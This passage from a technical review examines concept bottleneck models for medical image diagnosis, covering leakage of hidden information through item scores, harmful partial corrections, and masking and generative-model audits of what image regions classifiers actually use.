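Irfan and colleagues tested whether the grade depended on the measurements by setting them to zero in the trained model, one group at a time. Zeroing the joint-space measurements reduced the share of grade 4 knees that the system recognised from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees from 76% to 19%. It had little effect on the early grades. This is direct evidence that the system used joint-space narrowing to identify severe disease. The drops may overstate this reliance, though, because the system rescales its measurements so that zero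 is the average. Zeroing them therefore probably gives a badly worn knee an average joint space, which is a stronger change than withholding the measurements.

By contrast, zeroing the measurements of bone spurs or sclerosis changed the system's agreement with the radiologists' grades by less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The system may get the same information from the X-ray itself, but the measured values that a doctor would see had almost no influence on its grades. With all 50 numbers zeroed, agreement was still 0.745, compared with 0.844 for the complete system. A separate classifier that used only the numbers reached 0.629. Irfan and colleagues use this separate classifier to rank the importance of the findings, so the ranking describes a different model from the one that produces the grade.

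Other systems do not need experts to label findings in each image. *Aligning Human Knowledge with Visual Concepts Towards Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Explicd, which takes its criteria from a language model or from human experts. For the experiments, the researchers asked GPT-4 what each disease typically looks like. Its answers for colour included a mixture of black, brown and blue for melanoma and a uniform tan or brown for an ordinary mole. Explicd scores how closely the image matches each description, and a single linear layer converts the scores into a diagnosis. On a skin dataset with seven diagnoses, it was right in 90.0% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the better of two ordinary networks, and it was also ahead on the other four datasets.

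Explicd's training labels for each item are based on the disease, so every melanoma is labelled asymmetrical and multicoloured, whatever the lesion looks like. The early melanoma whose only checklist finding was regression structures would have received the full set of textbook features. Training therefore rewards the system for listing the typical signs of melanoma whenever anything in the image indicates melanoma. Such a list can restate the diagnosis in clinical terms, and Gao and colleagues' accuracy figures would not reveal this. Checking for it would require images in which experts had labelled each finding separately.

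*MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) departs further from the original design. It uses five criteria for each task. For skin lesions, these are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, dermoscopic structures and vascular patterns. Its accuracy was 89.2% on skin lesions, 96.1% on breast ultrasound and 84.3% on diabetic eye disease, compared with 85.5%, 92.4% and 79.5% for a standard bottleneck model.

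MedCORE represents each criterion by a vector (a long row of numbers) instead of a single score. It mixes the five vectors and then computes the diagnosis from a weighted sum of them. Training moves the border vector towards a text such as "irregular, asymmetric border with notching" even when the border is smooth, because the only label specific to each image is the diagnosis. This may teach the system which vector concerns borders, but not whether the border in a given image is irregular. A dermatologist who disagreed about the border would also have no single number to correct.

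### What the list costs

The most obvious drawback of these models is that experts must label the findings. Irfan and colleagues had two orthopaedic specialists review 400 to 500 images for each type of finding, and the resulting sclerosis detector had a ranking score of only 0.61. Even the Osteoarthritis Initiative's labels are incomplete, because its radiologists rated most findings only in people who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues recorded those findings as absent in everyone else.

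Ma and Gilhuijs tried to reduce the number of labels needed by giving the model statistics on how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant cases. With item labels for 10% of the patients, this raised the average item score for breast masses from 0.619 to 0.741. However, they calculated the statistics from fully labelled training data, so a hospital that labelled only 10% of its patients would need to get them from another source.

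Labelling the items with a vision-language model is cheaper still. Ma and Gilhuijs tested two such models, one trained on mammograms and one on chest CT scans, and both recognised the findings at about chance level. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that labels from these models could differ considerably from experts' labels on non-medical images. Bottleneck models trained on those labels often gave correct answers from poor items. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), models that combined a vision-language model with expert labels for a small part of the dataset predicted items much more accurately than models without the expert labels.

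The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. When identifying 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint bottleneck model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential ones about 24%. Joint training recovered most of the loss because it could alter the items to suit the answer. For lung nodules, Parveen and Zia measured the loss by training three kinds of network with and without a bottleneck. The bottleneck lowered the ranking score by 0.0625 in a convolutional network, by 0.0267 in the type they used for their main model, and by only 0.0035 in a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of the image with one another. The convolutional network without a bottleneck had the highest score, 0.908, and every bottleneck model scored at least 0.035 lower.

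Some of the loss is unavoidable if the list is incomplete, meaning that its items do not always determine the diagnosis. Even with perfectly accurate yes-or-no items, a bottleneck model must give the same answer for two patients who have the same findings but different diagnoses. In Koh and colleagues' knee data, the items could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees because of the missing ratings, so the researchers merged the two grades. They also dropped eight rare findings because there were too few examples to learn from and including them made the grading worse. Cysts were among the dropped findings, so the finished model could not list a cyst even when one was obvious on the X-ray.

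Designers can add a side channel that carries further information from the image to the diagnosis, as Knee-xRAI does. This recovers accuracy, but the diagnosis is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the list. Corrections also become less predictable, because the side channel may contain information about the finding that the doctor corrected.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that correcting a wrong item can increase the error of such a model. The final step learns from particular combinations of item scores and side-channel values. A correction changes the score but not the side channel, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training. In tests on bird images, they trained models with 50 items to perform well once a user had corrected every item. Yet in 91.2% of the correction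 sequences they tried, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A doctor who corrected only one or two findings could stop at such a point.

The increases were small, and an extra penalty during training cut the share of affected sequences to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes models that learn how the items and the side channel vary together, so that correcting an item also updates the side-channel values that normally accompany it.

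## How item scores carry information the list does not show

An item's score can contain information beyond whether the item is present. This is called leakage, and it can be large even when every item on the list is correct. Two lesions with identical lists can then receive different diagnoses because their scores differ.

### A correct list with the diagnosis hidden in it

Suppose half of all lesions have irregular streaks, and 70% of lesions with streaks are malignant, compared with 30% of those without. Someone who knows only whether a lesion has streaks can be right at most 70% of the time, by calling lesions with streaks malignant and the rest benign.

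Suppose a model gives each lesion one of four scores for streaks, and the screen shows "irregular streaks" when the score is above 0.5.

| Lesions (of 100) | Streaks score | What the list shows | True diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.9 | Irregular streaks | Malignant |
| 15 | 0.6 | Irregular streaks | Benign |
| 15 | 0.4 | No streaks | Malignant |
| 35 | 0.1 | No streaks | Benign |

The list is correct for all 100 lesions. But the model's final step can also diagnose every lesion correctly by learning that scores of 0.9 and 0.4 go with malignant lesions and 0.6 and 0.1 with benign ones. A plain weighted sum could not do this with one score, because the malignant and benign values alternate, but a small neural network could. The difference between 0.9 and 0.6 might come from ink, the colour of the lesion or anything else in the picture.

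Mutual information, written I(A; B), puts a number on this. It is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, measured in bits. Half of these lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis starts at 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Once the true item is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits

so the item carries 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits about the diagnosis. The score settles the diagnosis completely and carries the full 1 bit.

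Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual way of setting an item by hand, which is to replace its score with the 95th percentile of that item's scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Here those values are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a dermatologist confirmed the list for every lesion without changing any item. The streak scores of the 15 benign lesions with streaks would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the model would call them malignant. The scores of the 15 malignant lesions without streaks would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the model would call them benign. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 70%.

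### Two kinds of leakage, and the routes around the list

Let cᵢ be the true value of item i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the correct diagnosis. Task leakage means that the score carries more information about the diagnosis than the true item does:

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

Leakage between items means that two scores carry more information about each other than the two true items do:

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

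Streaks and a blue-white veil often occur together, so their scores should be somewhat correlated. But if a veil raises the streaks score even when there are no streaks, a doctor who removes streaks from the list also removes some of the evidence for the veil.

These definitions don't distinguish between harmless and harmful extra information. Pronounced streaks might be a stronger sign of melanoma than faint ones, but a score that is higher for pronounced streaks would count as leaky because the yes-or-no label doesn't record the difference. A score that is higher when there is ink on the skin would also count as leaky.

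Side channels, such as the one in Knee-xRAI, let information reach the diagnosis without passing through the scores at all. A hybrid model, for example, adds unnamed features to the bottleneck:

diagnosis = f(ĉ, z)

where z is a row of numbers that the network computes from the image and can use however it likes. Other models represent each item by a vector instead of a single number. The screen shows one probability calculated from the vector, while the final step reads the whole vector. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, counts the features in such bypasses as leakage too, shared among all the items.

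### One finding that did the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for task leakage on the same knee X-rays and ten items that Koh and colleagues had used. For each item, they trained a model with only that item in the bottleneck. For comparison, they also predicted the severity grade from the radiologists' own value for the item. If a score contained only the finding it was named after, the model should have predicted the grade no better than the radiologists' value did.

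| How the grade was predicted | Grading error with one item | Grading error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' item values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did much better than the comparison for every item, and with a single item it was nearly as accurate as with all ten. Joint training seems to have turned each score into an estimate of the grade. A radiologist who saw one finding on the list would reasonably suppose that the model had graded the knee from that finding.

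Margeloiu and colleagues consider the other two models similar to the comparison and suggest that independent training may be the only safe method. But the sequential model may leak some information. In their figures, its error was never higher than the error from using the true item and was up to 0.09 lower, even though the part that scores the items had learned nothing about grades.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed more directly that leakage does not require joint training. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two items, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both items were absent from every image and a model given only their true values would be right half the time. They trained the item network first, without reference to the task, and then trained a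 second network on its scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

This is because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A digit that looks a little like a 4 scores higher than one that looks nothing like it, and these resemblances help separate odd digits from even ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the image data that preserves some of its structure. Similarly, the exact streak score of a mole without streaks should depend on what else is in the picture.

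In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no properties were present, but the model had only two of the properties as items. When exactly one of those two is present, the answer depends on the missing third, so the true values of the two items allow a ranking score of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two items also carried information about the third property. Either item's score could be used to predict that property with a ranking score of about 0.75.

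It is risky to draw medical conclusions from a model whose item scores carry information the list does not show. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from items such as "increased tremors". Even if the tremor score predicts the disease well, tremors themselves may not, because the score may also carry information about other signs. In their three-property experiment, the final step gave one item more importance than it had.

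### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-based Models*, turned the two definitions into scores. *CBM-Bench* (2026), which adopts the first of them, gives the formula for concept-to-label leakage (CTL) as

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anything else is known. The result for a model is the average over its items. In the streaks example it would be 1 − 0.119, or about 0.88. A second score, for leakage between items, averages the excess information over pairs of items.

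Parisini and colleagues report that the scores predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it, which would make them useful. But a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for one training run of each of four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer item representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, an energy-based model, scored only 0.002, so its item scores contained little extra information, but it predicts its answer from the image instead of from those item scores. Anyone who uses CTL to judge whether a list is faithful therefore has to check separately that the model predicts its answer only from the list.

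*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two other tests, which examine a model's behaviour and so avoid estimating mutual information, which is difficult for continuous scores. In the first, the researchers shuffle the item labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or the answer, and retrain the model. Any accuracy above what such labels allow must come from leakage. The second compares a trained model's accuracy when it uses its own scores and when it receives the true items. True items should help, so a drop indicates that the model relied on something else in the scores. The streaks model would fail this test because its accuracy would drop from 100% to 70%. In the paper's experiments, a model built without expert item labels leaked strongly because its final step read the answer from the exact values of the scores.

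Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) take another approach in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* by measuring how much irrelevant items contribute to a decision. In a skin classifier, this would mean measuring how much items unrelated to melanoma contribute to a melanoma score.

### Scores that carry too little

Training on the diagnosis can also empty a score of its meaning. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Their model predicted two items, the volume of the left ventricle when full and when contracted. It then computed the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

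ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

No other information from the video could reach the result. When the researchers trained the model on the ejection fraction alone, its average error was 6.89 percentage points on 1,276 test videos. A network that predicted the ejection fraction directly had an error of 7.13, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Neither model was especially accurate. Always giving the same answer would have produced an error of 9.10, and an established video network had an error of 4.81.

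The predicted volumes, however, were far too small. The true averages were 91.6 millilitres for the full ventricle and 43.7 for the contracted one, with wide variation between patients. For all 1,276 videos, the model predicted between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres for the full ventricle and between 0.6 and 1.4 for the contracted one.

This happens because multiplying both volumes by the same factor doesn't change the ejection fraction. A ventricle that shrinks from 120 to 60 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 50%, and so does one that shrinks from 1.8 to 0.9. Nothing in the training therefore favoured the real volumes over tiny ones. Han and Kim describe this as the opposite of leakage, because the numbers carry less information than their names suggest. Cardiologists also use the volume of the full ventricle to see whether the heart is enlarged, and this model's figure would be useless for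 that.

Adding an error term in millilitres cut the average error in the full volume from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, while the error in the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points. The predicted full volumes still varied only about half as much as the true ones.

In an earlier attempt, the same researchers missed such a fault during training. They had added a penalty for getting the ratio of the two volumes wrong, but that penalty is algebraically identical to the error in the ejection fraction, so it gave the model no new information. The item error looked low throughout training because they measured it in normalised units, which hide the scale. Anyone who saw "1.8 mL" on a screen would notice the problem at once, but a display of relative values alone could hide it.

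### Remedies and what they cost

In the streaks example, exact scores can't leak information if the final step receives only "present" or "absent". The model is then right 70% of the time, as the true item allows. More generally, if every yes-or-no item is correct, the items match the true ones and can't carry anything extra. Incorrect items can still leak information. For example, if the model output "streaks present" for exactly the malignant lesions, all its diagnoses would be right, but 30% of its lists would be wrong, and a dermatologist could see that by looking at the skin.

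*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) likewise reports that yes-or-no items reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no items, defined by random dividing lines through the data, could capture a good deal about an image. A long list of items with doubtful definitions may therefore predict the diagnosis well even if a doctor learns little from it.

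The loss in accuracy depends on how much the items leave out. Almudévar and colleagues tested two designs that build on yes-or-no items. On bird photographs with about half of the usual groups of attributes, these designs were 75.5% and 73.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On animal photographs, one of them was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model. On two datasets of simple objects, where the chosen items gave little information about the shape to be predicted, accuracy fell from about 100% to between 24% and 30%.

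Independent training does not change the scores, but it prevents the final step from learning to use the extra information in them. That step learns from the experts' labels, in which the streaks item is either 1 or 0, so it is never trained on the pattern that links 0.4 with malignancy. It would treat 0.9 and 0.6 as stronger and weaker evidence of streaks and would again classify 70% of the lesions correctly. In Koh and colleagues' tests, independent training reduced accuracy slightly for knees and more for birds.

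A third approach is to remove the extra information from the scores themselves. An ordinary bottleneck model is trained so that each item can be predicted from its score. Almudévar and colleagues also require the score to be predictable from the item. Training sets one target value for "present" and another for "absent" and penalises the squared distance between each score and its target. In the streaks example, this would push 0.9 and 0.6 together until they no longer distinguished malignant from benign lesions. Researchers call the result a minimal representation.

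Almudévar and colleagues measured how far the scores reduced uncertainty about properties missing from the item list. On the two datasets of simple objects, the scores from an ordinary bottleneck model reduced it by 28.1% and 18.1%. The strictest minimal model brought both figures to zero, but its accuracy fell to 24.9% and 30.1%. On birds, the leakage measure fell only from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. A gentler penalty removed less information and did not reduce accuracy on birds. The researchers argue that the lost accuracy should not count against the method, because it had come from information that was not on the list.

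Two other ideas have worked less well. One is to give the model an extra, unnamed feature for whatever the items miss, in the hope that the named scores won't carry that information. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in their three-property experiment, the extra feature did not reliably capture the missing property and sometimes contained information about the other two. The other idea is to remove correlations between the item representations. This also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

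### The case for keeping some leakage

In a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He starts from the fact that item lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and no one can know in advance every item a future task will need. If the list lacks "scales", for example, a model restricted to the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. Having a language model propose the items does not solve this, because models built that way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also named an insufficient set of items as one cause of leakage.

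From this it follows that an accurate model must get some information from outside the items. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unnamed part r of the representation contains everything in the image x that bears on the diagnosis and is missing from the true items c:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The bar means "given that c is known". The second condition, localisation, is that an item's contribution to the diagnosis is in the part of the representation that a correction replaces. When this holds, a doctor who changes "streaks" changes only the information about streaks.

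To encourage both, he adds a term to the training error that measures how wrong the diagnosis is when every item is set to its true value and the unnamed features stay the same. The final step therefore has to learn to use corrected items. He suggests that localisation follows because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the same item again elsewhere.

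His main demonstration uses photographs of 200 bird species. He compared a hybrid model, which had 22 named items and 500 unnamed features, with an independently trained model that had only the 22 items. The hybrid model was right 73.3% of the time and the other 47.6%, although their items were almost equally accurate, with ranking scores of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting items improved the hybrid model, but several leaky models trained without the extra term hardly responded to corrections or got worse.

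He also compared how the two models used the items. For each species, the models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights in the final step, close to the 4.45 shared by two separately trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra term, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. He concludes that if the strict model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the hybrid one should not, and that critics have not defined interpretability precisely enough to test their claim.

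This is good evidence that a leaky model can accept corrections, but a later result limits it. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that a model can come as close as one likes to meeting his two conditions and still become much worse when someone corrects an item. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. In their bird experiments, the extra term worked as intended once a user had corrected every item, turning a small average harm into a small benefit. But it didn't protect the model before then, so most correction sequences still passed through a harmful point. In both their simulated data and the bird photographs, corrections did more harm when the listed items explained less of the answer. Leakage therefore helps accuracy most, and corrections need the most care, when a medical list has large gaps.

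Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a clinician who wants the complete reasons for a diagnosis can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from the items. He replies that partial explanations are still useful, that experts often give them too, and that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete.

The last point is true of the disease, since 22 attributes may not be enough to explain why a bird belongs to its species. It is less convincing about the model's output. If the final step receives only yes-or-no items, the items and their weights fully explain that step, even when the answer is wrong. They don't explain how the network detected each item. The hybrid model has that gap too, and its 500 unnamed features are also unexplained. Given the difference in accuracy, the hybrid model must have correctly identified at least a quarter of the test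 birds that the strict model got wrong, most likely because of the unnamed features. The overlap between the largest weights doesn't rule this out, because hundreds of small weights can add up to a large effect.

Espinosa Zarlenga also doesn't try to refute the worry that leakage helps a model exploit shortcuts. He calls it legitimate but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general. It matters to a dermatologist because unnamed features let a shortcut such as ink raise the melanoma score while every item on the list stays correct. If the model used only strict yes-or-no items, ink could change the diagnosis only by changing an item, which she could check against the skin.

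A clinician who mainly wants accurate diagnoses and a way to correct the model has good reason to prefer the leaky design. A clinician who wants complete reasons needs to know at least how much of each diagnosis came from outside the list. This is easy to calculate in a model like the hybrid one, because its final step is a weighted sum of named and unnamed features. If the unnamed share is large, she can see that the list is a minor part of the explanation, but not what the rest is.

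## Which parts of the image produce the diagnosis and each item

A model can correctly list "irregular streaks" for a mole but compute that item from something else in the image. Its accuracy on the item does not show this. If dark blotches usually accompany streaks, a score that responds only to blotches will usually be right about streaks, but it will be wrong about moles that have one without the other. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the image and record what happens to the items and the diagnosis.

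### How an item can be right for the wrong reason

One cause is that findings occur together. If every training image with a blue-white veil also showed an atypical pigment network, a model that detected only the pigment network would get both items right. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calculated how far this can go. Suppose a model already detects several other findings perfectly, and these provide s clues about the veil. Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α and is available in at least a fraction β of the images. The model can then predict the veil without looking at it, with an error rate of at most

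α + (1 − β)ˢ

The first term accounts for misleading clues and the second for images that contain no clue. With four clues, each available in half the images and right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. The formula is only a rough guide because the second term assumes that the clues occur independently, which clinical findings rarely do. Still, a model can do well on a list of correlated findings without learning to detect each one.

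Labels that apply to a whole class make this easier. In the bird dataset that most researchers use to test bottleneck models, Koh and colleagues gave every picture of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A bird whose tail is out of view still has a label for its tail. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels matched the original annotations of each photograph in about 82% of cases. A model that correctly reported what each annotator saw would therefore score about 82% against the species labels, while one that recognised the species and output its standard attributes would score 100%.

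Some of the disagreement is annotator error, since only one person annotated each photograph. But when the same researchers predicted the species from the per-image annotations alone, they were right at most 37.5% of the time. Widely used bottleneck models are right more than 70% of the time, so they probably use much information that the annotations don't contain. Explicd's training labels for skin lesions carry a similar risk, because every melanoma receives the textbook features of melanoma.

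A network can also get an item right by using a shortcut. A dermatologist may be more likely to lay a ruler beside a mole that worries her, and such moles often have irregular streaks. The ruler would then predict both "melanoma" and "irregular streaks", and a network could use it for either output. The shortcuts DeGrave and colleagues mention include rulers and dark corners in dermoscopic images, and skin markings and patients' clothing in ordinary photographs.

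A model can exploit a shortcut that is not a visible object or mark in the image. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes such a shortcut in a widely used collection of brain scans. Earlier researchers had shown that the type of tumour could be predicted from information outside the tumour, partly because of how the collection's creators had selected slices from each scan.

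### Whether an item's score depends on the right region

Raman and colleagues tested bird classifiers by blacking out parts of the photographs. If a model scores tail colour from the tail, covering the tail should change that score a lot, and covering another part should change it very little. In an ordinary bottleneck model, covering the relevant part changed an item's score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model seems to have inferred tail colour largely from the rest of the bird, which fits Margeloiu and colleagues' heatmaps, where item scores depended on the whole animal. The difference was larger in everyday scenes, where the items were objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one).

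The researchers also ran a harsher test on artificial pictures of triangles and squares. They left the relevant shape alone and searched for the changes elsewhere that would alter its score most. The shapes varied independently, so one gave no clue to another, and every network identified all of them correctly. The search still changed the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The result shows that irrelevant pixels can affect a score, but they may seldom do so in practice, because such a search can produce pictures unlike any a camera would take.

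The simpler covering test gave a better result on the same shapes. Covering the relevant shape changed a seven-layer network's score by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by 0.052. This suggests that a model can learn to use mostly the right region when its items vary independently and its labels are accurate. In further tests, training on more combinations of items made the scores more consistent between images with the same true item.

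Raman and colleagues also recommend models that represent each item by a vector, but their figures barely support this. In one such model, covering the relevant part of a bird changed the score by 0.035, and covering another part changed it by 0.034. Saralajew and colleagues take this to mean that the score hardly responds to the named part. On the artificial shapes, the figures for the same design were 0.380 and 0.355, so it separated relevant from irrelevant shapes far less well than the ordinary model did.

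### What better labels can fix

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argue that the problem comes mainly from the datasets. They made pictures of three playing cards, with an item for each card, and trained models to name the poker hand. In two versions of the dataset, the cards appeared in many combinations. In a third, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so some cards, such as the two and four of hearts, always appeared together.

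The models got over 99.9% of the items right in all three versions, with the highest accuracy in the third. The researchers used heatmaps to estimate which pixels had raised each item's score. When the card combinations varied, 70% to 80% of this evidence lay on the correct card for most items. For an ordinary network trained without item labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about the same as if the evidence were spread evenly over three cards. The share was also low for most items in the third version. The four of clubs was an exception, probably because it appeared in two different hands, so the model could learn to distinguish it from the cards that appeared with it.

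The results for chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays whose training labels came from software that reads radiology reports. When each image had its own labels, the heatmaps differed between findings and often overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined. When all images in a class shared labels, the heatmaps highlighted much the same areas for every finding. Even with per-image labels, an average of no more than about 40% of the evidence for a finding fell inside the outlines, and shared labels gave a higher figure for some findings, such as lung opacity.

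Accurate labels and varied combinations of findings therefore seem to help, but in medicine a developer can supply them only to a limited extent. Developers cannot choose which findings occur together in a patient. A hospital could collect more moles that have a veil but a normal pigment network, if it can find enough of them. The X-ray labels also contained errors, partly because the researchers counted every uncertain finding as present, so cleaner labels might have given a better result.

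### Masking a region

A masking test has four steps. The researcher records the model's scores for the original image, covers the region that contains a finding, and runs the model again. She then repeats this with an unrelated region of similar size as a control. The effect of the finding is

effect = (change when the finding is covered) − (change when the control region is covered)

She needs to calculate this for both the item and the diagnosis. Suppose covering the streaks at the edge of a mole lowers the streaks score from 0.9 to 0.3 but the melanoma probability only from 0.80 to 0.78. Suppose also that covering the control region changes neither. Then the model detected the streaks in the right place, but they had almost no influence on its diagnosis.

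In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) divided each of 40 photographs of the retina into about seven areas and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. After each change they recorded scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One set of scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a vision-language model.

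They then measured the correlation between how much of a finding they had covered and how much its score changed. For the vision-language model, the average correlation across the four source datasets was between 0.58 and 0.71 for vessels, but only between 0.18 and 0.45 for lesions. The lesion score seems to have depended less on the visible lesions than the vessel score did on the visible vessels. But vessels cross the whole retina, so covering more of them usually covers more of the photograph, which may have inflated their correlation. Neither system was making a diagnosis, so the test could not show whether a diagnosis would depend on these items.

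Masking can mislead because it creates unnatural images. A black patch has sharp edges and a uniform colour that may never have appeared in the training images, so a change in score may come from the missing finding or from the patch itself. On skin, a black patch might resemble very dark pigment and raise the melanoma score while hiding a sign of melanoma. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may not correspond to any plausible change in a retina, and that their results do not prove causation. Filling the region with blurred skin or the average colour makes the patch less conspicuous, but the image is still artificial.

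An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the model may not use the covered region, or it may normally use that region but get the same information from elsewhere in the image. A model that uses pigment from both halves of a mole might give the same answer when either half is covered. Covering both halves would reveal the dependence, but it would also make the picture even less natural.

Different masking tests can give conflicting results for the same model, as Akter and colleagues found with 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with brain tumours. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an extra term that rewarded heatmaps for changing in the same way as the image when it was flipped or cropped. The extra term did not use the radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

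| Measure | Ordinary network | With heatmap training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tumour type | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point of the heatmap inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Score when restoring highlighted pixels first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Score when removing highlighted pixels first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
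| Score when removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps matched the tumours better after the extra training, but there is no good evidence that they became more or less faithful. With a more faithful heatmap, the predicted probability should rise faster when the highlighted pixels are restored and fall faster when they are removed. The new network did better on the first test, the ordinary network did better on the second, and they tied on a third. The differences were no larger than the typical variation between the five test groups.

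A doctor looking at the new heatmaps would probably trust the network more, without good reason. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Given the known shortcut in this collection, the networks may have recognised many of these scans from what surrounds the tumour, though the heatmaps alone can't show whether they did.

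### Editing features with a generative model

An image generator can change a feature and still produce a realistic photograph. The journal paper *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave and colleagues, 2023) used this method to audit five skin classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The researchers trained two generators for each classifier, one on dermoscopic images and one on ordinary photographs. From a picture of a mole, the generator made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant, keeping both as close to the original as possible. The training penalised changes that did not affect the classifier's output.

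The generator changes images without labeling the changes, so two dermatologists described them. They worked independently and saw the pairs in random order, without information that might have biased them. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they could see, such as darker pigment in the lesion or more hair on the surrounding skin. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and noted whether it was usually in the benign or the malignant version. This procedure gives the features medical names, but it misses any change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice.

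Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it nearly always went with the malignant version. The exception was ModelDerm, which had never been trained on dermoscopic images and treated darker pigment in them as a sign of a benign lesion. Three classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks in dermoscopic images. Dermatologists use these signs too.

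The surrounding skin also affected the classifiers' answers. Prominent skin grooves made two of the classifiers more likely to answer "benign", and hair usually did the same in dermoscopic images. Pinker skin pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". The pink tint often covered the whole picture, which suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings. Some background features may be medically relevant, since brown spots can indicate sun exposure, but colour balance almost certainly should not affect a diagnosis.

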